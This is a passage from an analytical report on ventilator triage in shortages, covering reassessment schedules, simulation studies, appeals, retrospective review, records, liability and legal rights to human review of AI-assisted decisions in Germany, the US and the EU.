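| Lottery | Any day, because everyone enters a new draw |
| New York, original and revised | Days 2 and 5, then every 2 days |
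| Maryland | Days 1, 2 and 5, then every 2 days |
| Saskatchewan | Every 3 days |
| University of Pittsburgh | Every 3 days |
| University of California | Any day, but priorities usually change only every 3 days |

The simulated crisis begins when patients need more than 250 ventilators and ends after two consecutive days with a surplus. Under every strategy except first-come, first-served, the simulation allocates ventilators once a day, at 10 a.m. A ventilator that becomes free later stays idle until the next morning, so the model may somewhat exaggerate the shortage. The model also assumes that everyone who goes without a ventilator dies. To test this assumption, the researchers ran versions in which 10 or 30 percent of the patients who were denied a ventilator, but had survived in reality, still lived.

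It will be hard to tell which schedule is best even after the researchers publish the survival results, because the strategies also differ in their cutoffs and in how they account for existing illnesses. Comparing New York's two versions should be the most informative, since they differ only in how they rank blue patients.

### A German simulation that favors reallocation

Bartenschlager, Brunner and colleagues (2024) came to a much more favorable view of reallocation in *Evaluation of score-based tertiary triage policies during the COVID-19 pandemic*. They used records of 1,083 intensive care patients, including 247 with COVID-19, from the last four months of 2021 at the University Hospital of Augsburg. Their model fills a 60-bed unit and adds a queue of 12, 30 or 60 patients. On each of three days, the hospital can exchange up to 6, 12 or 30 patients in the unit for patients in the queue.

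The researchers ran each scenario 1,000 times under ten policies. Without exchange, about 24 percent of the patients in the unit died. Exchanging patients at random or by order of arrival made little difference. The best policy used SAPS II, a score from 0 to 163 for how sick an intensive care patient is. In the most extreme scenario, this policy lowered mortality by about 18 percentage points, to 5.7 percent, by the third day.

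That figure can mislead because it measures mortality in the unit after the exchange and appears to leave out the patients whom the hospital removed. If a hospital replaces its 30 sickest patients with 30 healthier ones, mortality in the unit will fall even if all 30 removed patients die elsewhere. Some of the healthier patients might also have survived without intensive care. The result therefore shows that SAPS II can identify patients who are likely to live, but not how many lives reallocation would save.

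The model also does little to test a time trial, because it uses each patient's first SAPS II score even for someone who has been in the unit for days. Its triage decisions therefore don't reflect how the patient responds to treatment. The New York simulations did use new scores at each assessment, but the rule often led to wrong conclusions from them.

### Is withdrawing a ventilator worse than withholding it?

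Many medical ethicists hold that withdrawing a treatment is no worse in itself than withholding it. If two patients will both die without a ventilator and have the same chance of surviving with one, it seems arbitrary to favor the one who arrived an hour earlier. A ban on withdrawal could also make doctors reluctant to try a ventilator when they are unsure that it will help, because they couldn't give it to someone else later. A time-limited trial lets them give such a patient a chance.

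Opponents reply that this argument was developed for a different situation. Doctors ordinarily withdraw a ventilator because the patient would refuse it or can no longer benefit. In reallocation, they take it from someone who may want to live and may be recovering, to give it to someone else. The patient and family have also come to rely on the treatment. People might be afraid to enter a hospital where they could lose their ventilator to a healthier stranger at any time.

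Telling patients at the start that they have the ventilator only for a trial period partly answers this objection, because they would know what to expect. But a patient who can't breathe is hardly free to refuse these terms.

Bartenschlager and colleagues cite critics who doubt that a score can separate individual patients with enough certainty, and who question reallocation for a slightly better prognosis. On this view, which falls between the other two, a committee could take a ventilator only when the difference between two patients is very large. This seems sensible given the New York results. Even someone who sees no moral difference between withdrawing and withholding should want strong evidence before a withdrawal, which an unchanged score of 6 does not provide.

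### How German law changed

When COVID-19 arrived, Germany had no law on who should get intensive care in a shortage, and doctors relied on recommendations from their professional associations. Nine people brought a constitutional complaint, arguing that doctors might give disabled patients a lower priority. In December 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court agreed with eight of them in its order *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021). It held that the legislature had violated the constitution by failing to protect disabled people and had to act as soon as possible.

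The Federal Constitutional Court accepted the chance of surviving the present illness as a criterion, but warned that using long-term survival would put disabled people at a disadvantage. The legislature could set criteria, require several people to decide, or choose other safeguards, as long as its choice took account of the need for swift medical decisions and avoided overburdening hospital staff. The court did not require a ban on reallocating ventilators.

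A new section 5c of Germany's Protection Against Infection Act took effect in December 2022. Its wording, in the Bundestag's *Drucksache 577/22* (2022), excludes already allocated intensive care capacity from any later allocation decision. Two doctors with intensive care experience generally had to examine the patients independently and agree on who got treatment, considering only each patient's current and short-term chance of survival.

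Doctors challenged the law, and the court declared it void on September 23, 2025. According to the operative text in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the official law gazette, section 5c is incompatible with the constitution's guarantee of occupational freedom. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) explains that the court found that the states, not the federal government, have the power to regulate triage, and so did not decide whether the content of the rules was acceptable. Two of the eight judges dissented.

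The ruling voided section 5c from the start, but the duty to protect disabled patients remains. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state commissioners for people with disabilities called on the states to agree on uniform rules immediately. Otherwise, each state could adopt its own rules, including a new ban on reallocation.

Doctors who reallocate ventilators still face legal risk after the end of the federal ban. While the ban was in force, Bartenschlager and colleagues warned that a doctor who carried out their best policy would be committing homicide. They also reported that German lawyers disagreed about how criminal law applies to reallocation, and the 2025 ruling decided a different question.

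### Acting first and checking later

Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends antibiotics for a patient who may have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A nurse could start the drug under a standing order, and a doctor could review the recommendation an hour later. If the system was wrong, the doctor can stop the drug, usually with little harm done. Now suppose the system recommends moving a patient out of intensive care to make room for another. This recommendation is just as urgent, but a doctor should review it before anyone acts on it. Once someone else is in the bed, correcting a mistake would mean moving that person out.

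A ventilator time trial follows much the same order. The hospital starts treatment quickly, then takes more time to decide whether to withdraw it. Some plans add an automatic review of each withdrawal. The hospital can later take the ventilator back from Mr. D, but it can't undo the death of another patient who needed it in the meantime. A hospital deciding whether an action is reversible therefore has to consider everyone the action affects.

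The later check also has to assess something useful at a useful time. Under New York's rule, the committee checks whether a patient has improved by a fixed hour, but it needs to know whether that patient is more likely to survive than the one waiting. With the antibiotics, an hour gives a doctor time to read the record but is too short to show whether the drug is working, so a continuing fever reveals very little about whether the AI system was right. The doctor should therefore ask whether the evidence justified starting the drug.

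If a hospital tests such a check on past cases, it should count both the errors the reviewers would have caught and the sound actions they would have reversed. It should also decide what happens if nobody completes the review on time. Continuing the antibiotics until a doctor is free is probably safer than stopping them automatically, but stopping automatically may be safer for a drug with dangerous side effects.

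## Appeals before a decision is carried out

An appeal lets a patient, a relative or a doctor challenge a triage decision before the hospital acts on it. If the decision was a mistake, an appeal can save the patient it affects, whereas a retrospective review can only help later patients. But an appeal takes time, and someone else may be waiting for the same ventilator. The policies of New York and two universities allowed only limited appeals, and Ontario's 2021 protocol allowed none.

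### The three systems New York considered

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law expected many people to be dissatisfied with ventilator decisions and agreed that a fair system needed some form of appeal. It compared three designs for appeals in its 2015 guidelines.

Live appeals would let physicians, patients and families challenge any triage decision before it took effect. The Task Force acknowledged that this gave patients the best protection against a wrongful refusal. Live appeals would also help people trust the system, and would expose abuse or individual errors sooner than a review after the fact. Ontario's planners had recommended in 2008 that hospitals consider such appeals. They wanted reviewers who had not made the original decision, preferably several.

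The Task Force decided against such broad appeals, mainly because of delay. Hearing them would take time and staff that hospitals might not have in a pandemic, and there could be so many that the process would cause deaths. Doctors have a duty to advocate for their patients, so they might challenge every withdrawal, even when the patient would die with or without a ventilator. The Task Force also thought an appeal was unlikely to change a decision that followed the guidelines, because the guidelines use only clinical criteria. Its focus groups seemed to accept the limits, since they concluded that live review was not possible in a pandemic.

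The argument about doctors is a little awkward, because New York took triage decisions away from bedside doctors partly so that they could argue for their patients, then limited appeals partly because it expected them to do so. The argument about clinical criteria covers only decisions that followed the rules, and the purpose of an appeal is to find the ones that didn't. Some of the criteria also require judgment, such as whether a patient's low blood pressure is irreversible.

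The second option was retrospective review alone, in which a committee would check every decision to refuse or withdraw a ventilator, perhaps daily, without delaying treatment. But the committee might discover a mistake only after the patient had died. It would also need staff and good records, and Indiana's planners warned in 2014 that a shortage of people could make both hard to provide.

The Task Force chose to combine procedural appeals before a decision takes effect with retrospective review. It thought courts would be more likely to find that this system met the requirements of constitutional due process, because an appeal could stop a wrongful withdrawal in time.

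Hospitals could allow fuller appeals if a new virus usually left patients some time before they needed a ventilator. A hospital with no staff to spare could drop live appeals and rely on retrospective review. That exception is understandable, but it means patients could lose the right to appeal just when committees are withdrawing the most ventilators. The Task Force also set no deadline for appeals and did not specify who would hear them.

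### Different appeals for refusal and withdrawal

University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) settles more of these details. It is a model policy that any hospital can adapt. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted an earlier version or were in the process of doing so by the time the Journal of the American Medical Association described it, according to Suresh, in *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?*

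Under the 2021 version, someone who challenges a first allocation can argue only that the triage team miscalculated the priority score or misused a tiebreaker. The team then recalculates the score. The grounds are limited because time is short. Hospitals should try to complete the first triage assessment within 90 minutes of recognizing that a patient will probably need critical care.

Suppose a bus driver has an 80 percent estimated risk of dying in the hospital. He gets 4 points, which puts him in the orange group, the middle of three priority groups. His daughter points out that the team overlooked his job. Frontline essential workers get 1 point off, so his corrected score is 3 and he moves to the red group, which gets ventilators first. The correction takes a minute or two and could save his life.

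A dispute over prognosis is harder to resolve this way. The policy adds 4 points for patients whom doctors expect to die of an end-stage condition within a year, even if they survive the present illness. Pittsburgh deliberately did not list such conditions, so that doctors would assess each patient individually. This may be fairer than a list, but the team can redo the addition correctly and still rely on a mistaken prognosis. The team is also checking its own work, so if it misread a record the first time, it may do so again.

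Pittsburgh provides a fuller appeal when the team wants to withdraw a ventilator. The person appealing explains their reasons to the triage officer, and the team explains its decision. The officer rejects objections to the allocation framework itself but must immediately send any other appeal to a Triage Review Committee, which is independent of the triage team and the treating team. At least three people hear the case, such as a senior doctor or nurse, a hospital lawyer, an ethicist or an off-duty triage officer. They can confer by telephone and decide by majority vote, and their decision is final. They have no fixed time limit but must decide quickly enough to avoid harming patients waiting for the ventilator.

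This is broader than New York's procedural appeal. A family could argue that the team was wrong to conclude that the patient was deteriorating, but not that the policy should give deterioration less weight.

The Pittsburgh policy gives two reasons besides time for treating withdrawal differently from a first allocation: it may cause more moral concern, and it depends more on clinical judgment. People who see no moral difference between withholding and withdrawing a ventilator will reject the first reason. The second is only partly convincing, because the one-year prognosis used in a first allocation is also a clinical judgment. The argument about time seems better, because a patient already on a ventilator can usually survive a short hearing, while a patient waiting for one may not.

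### Automatic review in California

The University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Resources under Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) limits appeals to whether the triage team calculated the score correctly. Patients and families can't appeal directly. An appeal must come from the attending physician, who should take the family's concerns into account, or from another licensed worker caring for the patient, such as a nurse or respiratory therapist, who has consulted the attending physician. This probably prevents some hopeless appeals, but a family with a good case has to persuade a clinician to take it up.

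A Triage Review Committee must review every proposed reallocation before it happens, so nobody has to appeal a withdrawal. The committee also reviews every allocation decision about a patient who can't make decisions and has nobody to speak for them. In each review, it checks again for catastrophic conditions and recalculates the score from all the relevant information. It should ideally finish within 30 minutes of the request, but there seems to be no public record of a committee doing so in a real shortage.

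Automatic review matters most for patients who are unlikely to appeal. A system that waits for complaints could favor people who argue well, as may have happened with privately insured patients in Geneva. Automatic review also removes New York's concern that doctors would flood the committee with appeals against withdrawals, since the committee would already review every withdrawal.

If each review took 30 minutes, one committee would need more than 14 hours to review the 29 withdrawals on the worst day of the New York simulation. A hospital facing that many would need several committees, or some patients would wait much longer.

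California's committee may also be less independent than Pittsburgh's, because it should ideally include representatives of the triage officers and teams. Hospitals can add a member of the public who doesn't work for them. An outsider may be more willing to ask why a patient is losing a ventilator, but will have to rely on the other members for medical knowledge.

| | Who can start a review | Grounds | Who decides | Time limit |
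|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Physicians, patients and families | Procedural or technical error | Not specified | None set |
| Pittsburgh, first allocation | Patients, families and clinicians | Wrong score or tiebreaker | The triage team | "Real time" |
| Pittsburgh, withdrawal | Patients, families and clinicians | Anything except an objection to the framework | Independent committee | Before delay harms those waiting |
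| California, appeal | A clinician caring for the patient | Wrong score | Triage Review Committee | Ideally 30 minutes |
| California, reallocation | Automatic | None needed | Triage Review Committee | Ideally 30 minutes |

A patient in California would stay on the ventilator while a decision to withdraw it is reviewed, because the review comes before the ventilator is reallocated. Both university policies let doctors stabilize a patient, with temporary breathing support if necessary, until the triage officer can assess them. But neither policy's appeal rules specify whether that support continues while a patient appeals being refused a ventilator.

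If doctors stop temporary support when the triage team refuses a ventilator, an appeal may be useless because the patient may die before anyone can correct the score. If they continue the support, the patient is using a ventilator, and ending it looks much like a withdrawal. In Pittsburgh, whether it counts as a refusal or a withdrawal could determine if the patient gets a recalculation or a hearing before an independent committee. A hospital should decide before a shortage what happens to temporary support during an appeal. It could, for example, continue the support for a fixed number of minutes while someone rechecks the score.

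### What a narrow appeal can't correct

Mr. D, the patient whose SOFA score stayed at 6, could lose his ventilator under New York's rule without anyone making a mistake. If his doctor appeals, the committee will recalculate his score from the same six measurements and get 6 again. Many patients like him in the New York simulation would have survived if they had kept their ventilators, but recalculating their scores would not have saved any of them, because the computer had already applied the rule as written. The automatic review California planned would have the same weakness if the committee only rechecked the score.

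Planners had good reason not to let patients challenge the rule itself in individual appeals. A committee can't sensibly reconsider a state's rationing policy in half an hour at one family's request. If it made an exception for Mr. D, someone else would go without a ventilator, and patients like him whose doctors had not appealed would still lose theirs.

The objection still needs to reach someone who can change the rule. A hospital could record every appeal it rejects for challenging the policy and send them to the policy's authors each day. If ten doctors report in the first week that stable patients are losing ventilators under the rule, the authors could suspend that part of it. Many more patients might die if they waited for a full retrospective review.

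A narrow appeal can also miss errors that favor someone else. Suppose nobody measures Ms. E's liver or kidney function, and the triage team treats both as normal. The resulting score puts her in a lottery with Mr. F, and she wins the ventilator. Mr. F has no reason to question his own score. His family can't see Ms. E's records, so they wouldn't know her score was wrong, and her family has no reason to complain. To find the error, a reviewer has to check both patients' scores. California's policy refers only to recalculating "the score," so it isn't clear that the committee would also check the score of the patient receiving a reallocated ventilator.

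Even an error in the patient's own score may go unnoticed if the family doesn't know how the team reached it. Under California's policy, the family should receive a plain-language written explanation of the triage and appeals process. They should also be told, through an interpreter if necessary, which medical facts supported the decision and what could happen without critical care. Under Pittsburgh's policy, the treating clinician or triage officer should be ready to explain the calculation on request.

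These requirements are useful, but a relative who has just heard that someone may die is poorly placed to check a score. The relative may know about the bus driver's job but is unlikely to spot a wrong creatinine result. The treating doctor is more likely to notice the error, which is a reason to give the doctor the completed score sheet as well as the decision.

### Ontario's protocol without appeals

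Ontario's January 2021 protocol gave patients no quick way to appeal, although the province's planners had recommended in 2008 that hospitals consider one. If a doctor entered the wrong illness in the online calculator, the patient had no formal way to get the mistake corrected before the hospital acted on it.

The AODA Alliance objected to the lack of appeals. But a New York-style appeal would have addressed only a small part of the complaints from the Alliance and the Ontario Human Rights Commission, because it would have left the frailty scale and the other disputed criteria in place.

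An appeal could have enforced the designers' instruction to count frailty only when it was part of a progressive illness. If a doctor counted a stable disability as frailty, a relative could have pointed out the mistake, and a second doctor could have checked the patient's history within minutes. Without appeals, disabled patients depended on exhausted doctors remembering the instruction.

The protocol's designers had defended it partly by arguing that every patient got the same assessment. That is a reason to use common criteria, but not to stop patients from correcting false entries. A patient whose form contains a mistake has not really had the same assessment as everyone else.

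New York's concerns about delay and staffing would be a better defense of Ontario's choice. They are persuasive reasons to rule out long hearings on any subject, but much weaker reasons to rule out a quick recalculation, which even Pittsburgh's most limited appeal provides. Hospitals that can spare a doctor to fill in the form can probably spare one to check it when someone identifies a specific error.

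### Legal rights to a human review

Some laws give people a right to human review when a computer makes or influences an important decision about them. Legislators wrote these laws largely for decisions about things like loans, jobs and insurance, where a person can usually survive a wait of several weeks.

In the European Union, the best-known example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organization that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The article further limits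 decisions that use health data.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it generally doesn't apply when a doctor considers an AI system's recommendation and then makes the decision. A patient could therefore lose this protection even if the doctor had only a minute to look at the case. The article also sets no deadline suited to an emergency.

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a person could appeal an adverse decision in which a high-risk AI system had been a substantial factor. The appeal had to include human review if that was technically feasible. The bill made an exception for cases where an appeal was not in the person's best interest, including when "any delay might pose a risk to the life or safety" of that person.

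This exception would not have fitted ventilator triage well, because a patient who is about to lose a ventilator is safer if the hospital waits, while the delay endangers the person next in line. Pittsburgh's policy requires the committee to decide before the delay harms people in the queue. A hospital might instead have relied on a separate clause of the Colorado act, which allowed immediate steps to protect the life or physical safety of the consumer "or another individual." The act also exempted some AI recommendations that needed a health care provider to implement them, provided they were not considered high risk.

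The 2024 act never took effect, so no court will have to decide how these provisions apply to triage. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The new act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

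The Colorado General Assembly's new act keeps a right to human review after an adverse outcome, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable." The section that creates this right has no exception for danger to life. A person also has a right to ask an organization to correct false personal data, but that right doesn't cover predictions or scores. This arrangement resembles a procedural appeal, except that the human reviewer must also reconsider the decision as a whole.

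According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), human review is meaningful only if the reviewer is trained for it and has authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence rather than default to the system's output, and needs information about the system's inputs, its limitations and the main factors behind the result. This standard is in one respect more demanding than Pittsburgh's check on a first allocation, because a reviewer who only redid the addition would not have considered the primary evidence.

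Most hospital patients won't benefit from this right, however. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that the act largely exempts organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, unless they are making employment decisions. These organizations must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. If they use an automated system to decide who gets financial assistance, they must provide more detail, including how to request human review where it is available. A patient in a Colorado hospital may therefore have a clearer way to challenge an AI system's role in a decision about financial assistance than in one about who gets a bed.

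The state's hospital association, CHA (2026), reported that hospital leaders had joined the governor's AI task force and secured this exemption. It argued that the 2024 act was not built with health care in mind and could have imposed requirements that didn't match how hospitals deliver care. This worry is reasonable for ventilators, because the new act's ordinary rules give an organization 30 days after an adverse decision to explain the technology's role. An explanation that took the full 30 days would usually come far too late. But the legislature could have required faster review for urgent care instead of leaving it to hospitals.

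Colorado took a different approach to health insurers. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1139* (2026) bars them from denying coverage for lack of medical necessity based solely on an AI system's output. A licensed clinician or another competent regulated professional must review the case before the insurer issues the denial. The patient doesn't have to request the review or know that the insurer used AI. This is close to California's automatic review of withdrawals, although insurers usually have more time than a triage committee.

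Automatic review also seems better when a hospital's AI system recommends taking a bed or machine from one patient to give to another. A family that received only a general notice at admission wouldn't know that software influenced this decision, so they often wouldn't use a right to appeal. The reviewer should check the original records of both patients. For a first allocation, when there may be only a few minutes, the hospital could show the treating doctor the facts the system used and let the doctor stop the decision by identifying a specific error. Complaints about the system's general method would go to someone with the authority to change or suspend it.

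## Review after the fact, records and liability

An appeal catches only the mistakes that someone notices before the hospital acts. Retrospective review covers every decision, including those nobody challenged, but the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law acknowledged that a review might find a mistake only after the patient had died. Review can still protect later patients if reviewers can reconstruct what happened from the records and someone has the power to change the rules. The records may also be used in court, where judges have to decide who is liable for the harm.

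### What reviewers check, and how often

According to the Task Force, Ontario's 2008 influenza plan proposed that a committee regularly review, for example daily, all decisions to withhold or withdraw ventilators. The committee would check whether triage officers had followed the rules and whether the rules were still saving as many lives as possible. New York also wanted both checks but specified only that they be periodic.

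Reviewers can check by the next morning whether officers followed the rules, and reviewing cases daily may save some patients. Under New York's guidelines, people who don't get a ventilator stay in the pool of eligible patients and receive other treatment until a ventilator becomes free. If reviewers find that Mr. B was classed as yellow instead of red because of a laboratory mix-up, and he is still alive, the committee can correct his color before the next lottery, whereas a weekly review would probably find the mistake too late to help him.

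Checking the rules themselves takes longer, because reviewers need to know who survived. Christian explained that Ontario's planners meant their 2006 protocol to guide only the first days or weeks of a pandemic. After that, a central triage committee would revise it using data on patient outcomes and bed supply. The planners wanted every patient who received critical care to survive, a target they admitted was idealistic. A committee with that target would have had good reason to change New York's rule, given how many red patients died in the 2023 simulation. But COVID-19 patients stayed on ventilators so long that the evidence would have taken weeks to build up.

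Reviewers also learn little from patients who are refused a ventilator and die, since nobody can tell whether one would have saved them. They could learn more from patients who fail a time trial but keep their ventilators because nobody else is waiting, which New York's guidelines allow. If many of these patients recover, the trial is probably too short.

Studies of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic had already pointed to this problem. They eventually found that patients needed longer on a ventilator than the standard trial gave them, Fink said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Crisis Standards of Care* (2021). New York's 2015 guidelines still kept the 48-hour and 120-hour assessments from Ontario's 2006 draft. John Hick, an emergency physician in Minnesota, told the same workshop that planners had used H1N1 data to revise guidelines in 2014, but that some states' plans still contained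 outdated information. So a finding may not change a plan unless a particular person or committee is required to act on it.

In Ontario's design, that was the central committee's job. Triage officers answered to the committee and could not change the protocol themselves, because patients in different hospitals would then face different rules. An officer who thought a quirk of the protocol had wrongly put a patient in the blue category could ask the committee for an exception, and the committee could authorize a 48-hour trial of care. Ten such requests about the same kind of patient would be a good reason to revise the protocol before any survival data arrived.

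### Who should review, and by what standard

Some hospitals planned a separate body for this work. SCVHHS's *Crisis Standards of Care During a Public Health Emergency*, the policy of a public hospital system in California, provides for a Triage Oversight and Review Committee alongside the triage teams. Washington State's plan also has an oversight committee. But reviewers from the same hospital may be reluctant to criticize exhausted colleagues, or may share their assumptions.

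At the 2021 report's workshop, the physician Dan Hanfling proposed federal investigators modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents. They would arrive during a disaster, collect data and report in real time. Hick agreed that this analysis was important but said hospitals doing triage also needed their own continuous checks. The two approaches would complement each other, since outside investigators could compare hospitals but would be unlikely to review every case each morning.

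According to Christian, the standard for judging a doctor should be what another reasonable physician would have done in the same circumstances. The planners conceded that this might be hard to determine in a pandemic, because few physicians would have faced anything similar. A written protocol helps, since reviewers can at least check whether the doctor followed it.

Reviewers who know that a patient died may also judge the decision more harshly than they would have at the time, although the death by itself does not show whether the decision was correct. A hospital could reduce this problem by hiding the outcome from the people who check whether the triage team followed the rules. A different group, or the same one at a later meeting, could then use the outcomes to judge the rules themselves.

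### What a record must hold

A story from the same workshop shows how a record can mislead. Matthew Wynia, a bioethicist, worked on the USNS Mercy, a US Navy hospital ship sent to Indonesia after the 2004 tsunami. The ship could take 900 patients but, by Wynia's account, never held more than about 50, despite enormous need on shore. Wynia eventually learned that the triage officer was applying an unwritten rule that "no one was to die on the ship," so staff hesitated to bring very sick patients aboard. Someone reading the refusals one at a time might have mistaken each for an ordinary clinical judgment.

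Fink described a woman in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake who needed oxygen for a chronic condition. Her hospital was short of oxygen and had limited it to surgery, so staff decided to wean her off it slowly. But nobody told her about the plan or carried it out. Staff moved her without oxygen to another site, and she went into respiratory crisis on the way. She survived for several more months because the next hospital treated her. A record of the decision alone would have described a gradual withdrawal that never took place.

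To reconstruct a ventilator decision, a reviewer would need roughly the following:

| Entry in the record | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|
| Each measurement, its time, and any that are missing | Whether the score was right, and whether the team treated an untested organ as healthy |
| The version of the rule, and the resulting score and color | Whether the team applied the rule in force that day |
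| Every patient considered for the same ventilator | Whether an error in someone else's score decided the case |
| Ventilators free, and attempts to borrow one or transfer a patient | Whether the hospital had to ration at all |
| Any lottery draw or tiebreaker | Whether the team used the permitted method |
| Who decided, who withdrew over a conflict of interest, and any disagreement | Who can explain the decision |
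| What staff told the family, and any appeal | Whether the family had a real chance to object |
| What staff did afterwards, and when | Whether they carried out the decision as made |
| How the patient fared | Whether the rule predicts survival |

The entry on supply is easy to overlook. If the clinician who didn't know about the state's delivery of ventilators had withheld one, a record of only the patient's condition could have made the decision look justified.

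Record keeping also takes staff away from patients. Indiana's planners, whom the Task Force quotes, wrote that saving lives directly should come before record keeping and later analysis when the two conflict. That seems right, but the team needs much of the information in this record anyway. A triage team could keep the form it used, add the time and the names of its members, and leave the rest to a record keeper such as the one on each of Washington's teams. Without at least that much, the public would have to trust hospital decisions that nobody could check.

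### The protection New York wanted for doctors

A doctor who reallocates a ventilator risks civil or criminal liability and the loss of their medical license. The Task Force reviewed New York's laws in 2015 and found the existing protection incomplete. The state's Good Samaritan laws, for example, cover only unpaid emergency help given away from proper medical equipment, so they don't protect doctors who reallocate ventilators in hospitals.

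The Task Force considered whether new legislation should bar lawsuits, let people sue but protect doctors from liability, or pay the costs of doctors who lost. It recommended protection from liability. Barring lawsuits might protect people the legislature did not mean to protect, while paying a doctor's costs would still leave the doctor with the burden of litigation and a damaged reputation.

The proposed law would protect paid staff, contractors and volunteers equally from civil liability, criminal liability and professional discipline, as long as they acted in good faith. It would not cover willful misconduct or gross negligence, which is much worse than an ordinary careless mistake. One legal article argued that removing a breathing tube under the guidelines might count as willful misconduct, because the doctor knows the patient will probably die. The Task Force disagreed, but a legislature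 could settle the matter by explicitly mentioning such withdrawals in the law.

The Task Force also suggested requirements for ventilator guidelines to meet before the law protects people who follow them. The guidelines should rank patients by objective clinical criteria that predict survival, provide palliative care for everyone, and include an appeals process. They should also provide for clear communication with patients or their representatives about triage, appeals and palliative care. Guidelines that favored people by social status or discriminated by race would not qualify. The list doesn't include record keeping or retrospective review, although the Task Force recommended retrospective review elsewhere. A hospital might therefore qualify without keeping the records that would show whether its staff had acted in good faith.

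The recommendation is also inconsistent about who should be protected. The Task Force rejected a broader Good Samaritan law partly because it would protect people who refused to follow the guidelines. A few pages later, it recommended protecting anyone who provides care in good faith during the emergency, whether or not they follow the guidelines. It may have wanted to avoid gaps in protection, since most care in a pandemic has nothing to do with ventilator triage. But immunity gives doctors little reason to follow the guidelines if they get it either way.

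### Immunity during the pandemic

At least 37 states passed immunity protections for health care providers during the pandemic, according to Valerie Gutmann Koch, who had worked on New York's guidelines. She spoke at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Evolving Crisis Standards of Care and Ongoing Lessons from COVID-19* (2022). Protection varied widely. James Hodge, a public health law professor, told the same workshop that some protections covered only certain claims or jobs, and some lasted only as long as the emergency. He added that the main laws protecting health workers and volunteers cover negligence but not gross negligence or intentional misconduct.

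In 2015, the Task Force found that states differed in how they protected health care providers from liability. Virginia protected any health care provider who could not give normal care because a disaster had caused a shortage, unless the provider was grossly negligent. Colorado protected providers who complied completely and in good faith with the state's emergency orders. Only Colorado, Hawaii and Maryland gave health workers immunity from criminal liability.

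One reason to grant immunity is that a doctor who fears a lawsuit might refuse to withdraw any ventilator, which would in effect return the hospital to first-come, first-served. Doug White, a critical care physician at the University of Pittsburgh, told the National Academies workshop that many health workers feared legal consequences even when they followed state triage guidelines exactly. Another reason is that it seems unfair to punish someone for carrying out a policy that the state wrote and told them to use.

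But White also warned that overly broad immunity can infringe the rights of patients with legitimate malpractice claims. If a tired clerk types the wrong creatinine value and Mr. B dies without a ventilator, the mistake is probably ordinary negligence. Immunity would leave his family without compensation for an error that retrospective review should find. Broad immunity can also cover harm that has little to do with rationing. Workshop participants discussed a news report of 10,000 patients who caught COVID-19 in hospital, some after staff had put them in rooms with infected patients. Hodge thought that a hospital could be liable for neglecting basic precautions and would be hard to shield from liability for gross negligence.

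Some legal scholars think doctors need no special immunity, because courts already judge them by what was reasonable in the circumstances, including a shortage. Others reply that nobody can be sure how a court would apply this flexible standard to withdrawing a ventilator. The argument depends partly on whether immunity changes what doctors do. Jennifer Piatt, a public health lawyer, expected liability protection to make clinicians more willing to help in an emergency, but questioned whether it would make them more likely to use crisis standards. The pandemic gives her doubt some support, since most states passed immunity laws but very few triage committees were used. Political reluctance and the efforts to avoid rationing probably mattered more than immunity.

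Immunity that depends on a declaration also gives less protection to doctors who are forced to ration without one. The Task Force suggested that protection might begin only after the governor declared an emergency and the health commissioner announced that the guidelines applied.

A compensation fund could help the family without blaming the doctor. The Task Force describes a Virginia program, financed by participating hospitals, doctors and insurers, that pays for the care of babies who suffer certain neurological injuries at birth. Families don't have to prove fault, but they can't sue over an injury the program covers. The Task Force doubted that a similar fund for triage would have a steady source of money. People with large claims might still sue unless the law made the fund their only remedy. Still, a fund would offer Mr. B's family compensation, which immunity alone would not.

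Liability also affects what staff write down. If they expect a lawyer to read their notes, they may leave out doubts and disagreements, which reviewers often most need to see. New York already protects people who, in good faith and without malice, give information to hospitals' malpractice-prevention programs or serve on quality assurance committees. A triage law could protect candid statements to reviewers in the same way, while leaving the original measurements and decisions open to patients and courts.

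### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules on human oversight and records for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should lead them to reject it.

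A hospital that uses such a system is a "deployer" under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system and report serious incidents. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically, and the hospital must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months is short for malpractice claims, which patients in New York generally have two and a half years to bring.

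These logs may also be less detailed than a triage record. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, the Act lists the minimum that logs must record, including who verified each result. It has no such list for medical systems. A medical system's log could therefore show what the system recommended at 3:12 a.m. but not whether the doctor who approved the recommendation had opened the patient's chart.

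None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready. The law firm Cooley lists these new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
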